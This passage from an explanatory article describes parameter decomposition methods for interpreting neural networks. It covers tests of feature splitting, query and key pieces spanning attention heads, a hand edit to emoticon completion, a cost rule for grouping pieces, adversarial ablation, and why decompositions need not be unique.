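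The researchers also tested for feature splitting by giving the method between half and four times as many pieces. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. This is good evidence that the method doesn't split pieces just because it has room. However, the count depends on the cut-off for being in use. The main decomposition has about 10,000 pieces by one cut-off and no more than 7,000 by another. A stable count also doesn't guarantee that the same pieces reappear, as happened with the worm's signalling groups.

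Some pieces span several of the model's attention heads. A head determines how much information to take from each earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. One query piece and one key piece together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Ablating that query piece greatly reduced this attention, while ablating most other query pieces had very little effect. An analyst who treated each head as a unit would have split this mechanism among several units.

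Finally, the researchers edited the model by hand. They chose one piece active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes to, so that the model would complete them with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked but also affected other text. A small add-on trained on 947 examples did better on both counts. When trained on ten examples, the add-on disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons. The edit is still useful evidence, because changing what a piece writes is a different intervention from the ablations that shaped the pieces.

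### Grouping pieces into mechanisms

A mechanism may need more than one rank-one piece, and its pieces may lie in different matrices. In the toy networks, the researchers grouped pieces by eye, using what they knew about the answer. For the language model, they wrote a rule that looks for the grouping with the lowest cost:

cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + α × r)

s is the number of tokens that need at least one piece in the group, k is now the number of groups, and r is the number of pieces in the group. The log₂ k term is the number of bits needed to identify which group a token needs, so it favours fewer, larger groups. The other term favours small groups, because an analyst has to examine every piece in a group even if the token needs only one.

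The analyst chooses α. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two single pieces are each needed by the same number of tokens. If α is 1, the rule merges them when more than about 13% of the tokens that need one also need the other. If α is 10, the threshold is 60%, and if α is 60, it is 90%.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune α carefully, because most pieces were easy enough to interpret on their own. The rule starts with every piece in its own group and chooses merges partly at random, favoring those that lower the objective most, so repeated runs may give different groups. It also considers only whether the model needs pieces at the same token. When a model copies an earlier word, it may need the query piece at one token and the key piece at another, and the rule would have no basis for grouping them.

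### What the analyst still chooses

None of the methods has a general definition of "simple". Braun and colleagues note that penalising rank favours mechanisms within a single layer, because the same computation can have a higher total rank when a network spreads it over several layers. The adversarial method favours rank-one pieces that are each needed for few inputs. Its developers say they have no reason to think this is the best measure of simplicity.

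The data matter because the importances describe what the network needs on the inputs the analyst supplies. In the three-number example, if the first two numbers were always on together, the network would always need the first two column matrices together. The grouping rule would then merge the two matrices for any α, even though the weights would be the same.

How large a mechanism appears also depends on which ablations the analyst allows. The researchers looked for the pieces the language model needs to close the angle bracket after "< u , v". If the analyst removes all the other pieces together, 14 are enough, but those 14 fail completely when an adversary chooses what to remove. Under adversarial ablation, the explanation for the shorter prompt "< u" needs 162 pieces.

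A stricter adversary isn't always better. Many unimportant pieces may each have a tiny effect on the output, and these effects normally cancel out. An adversary that removes only the pieces with negative effects can cause a large change, as it did with the 100 pairs. To limit this, the researchers make the adversary use the same ablations on a whole batch of texts when they evaluate the decomposition. Even so, the KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. They say they don't know how much resistance to require, and suggest basing it on the ablations an analyst might realistically want to make.

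Bushnaq and colleagues also say that working with weights avoids choosing a replacement value for an ablated activation. But when a piece is weakened towards zero, a constant contribution counts as necessary, as it does under zero ablation in a circuit. For example, one piece in the last attention layer seems mainly to set the usual size of the activations. Ablating it ruined the prediction, while ablating the other output pieces in that layer's part of the bracket explanation lowered the model's confidence only from 55% to 50%.

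### Causal by design, but not unique

Researchers draw the boundaries of neuron clusters first and intervene on them afterward. Stochastic and adversarial decomposition include the interventions in training. The loss is high if removing supposedly unimportant pieces changes the output, so a successful decomposition is causal by design, at least for the inputs and ablations used in training. But two decompositions can have equally low losses, so the loss may not determine a single way to divide the network.

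Bushnaq and colleagues tested a toy network with an extra matrix in the middle that passes the two hidden values on unchanged. We can add such a matrix to the three-number example and split it in different ways:

```
[ 1  0 ]   [ 1  0 ]   [ 0  0 ]   [  0.25  -0.43 ]   [ 0.75  0.43 ]
[ 0  1 ] = [ 0  0 ] + [ 0  1 ] = [ -0.43   0.75 ] + [ 0.43  0.25 ]
```

With the first split, the network needs only one piece when the first number is on, and both pieces when either of the others is on. With the second split, the number that needs only one piece is the second. The second split is the first rotated by 120 degrees, the angle between the directions for the three numbers, so if the numbers are on equally often, every term in the loss has the same value for both splits. An analyst with the first split might think the network has a special mechanism for the first number, but that impression would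 come from the choice of split. Grouping the two pieces gives the same matrix either way, though the grouping rule will merge them only if α is low enough.

Backups cause another kind of tie, much as they do in circuit discovery. If either of two pieces can produce an answer without the other, the method can mark either one as important and let the adversary ablate the other freely. Both descriptions have one important piece and hold under every permitted ablation.
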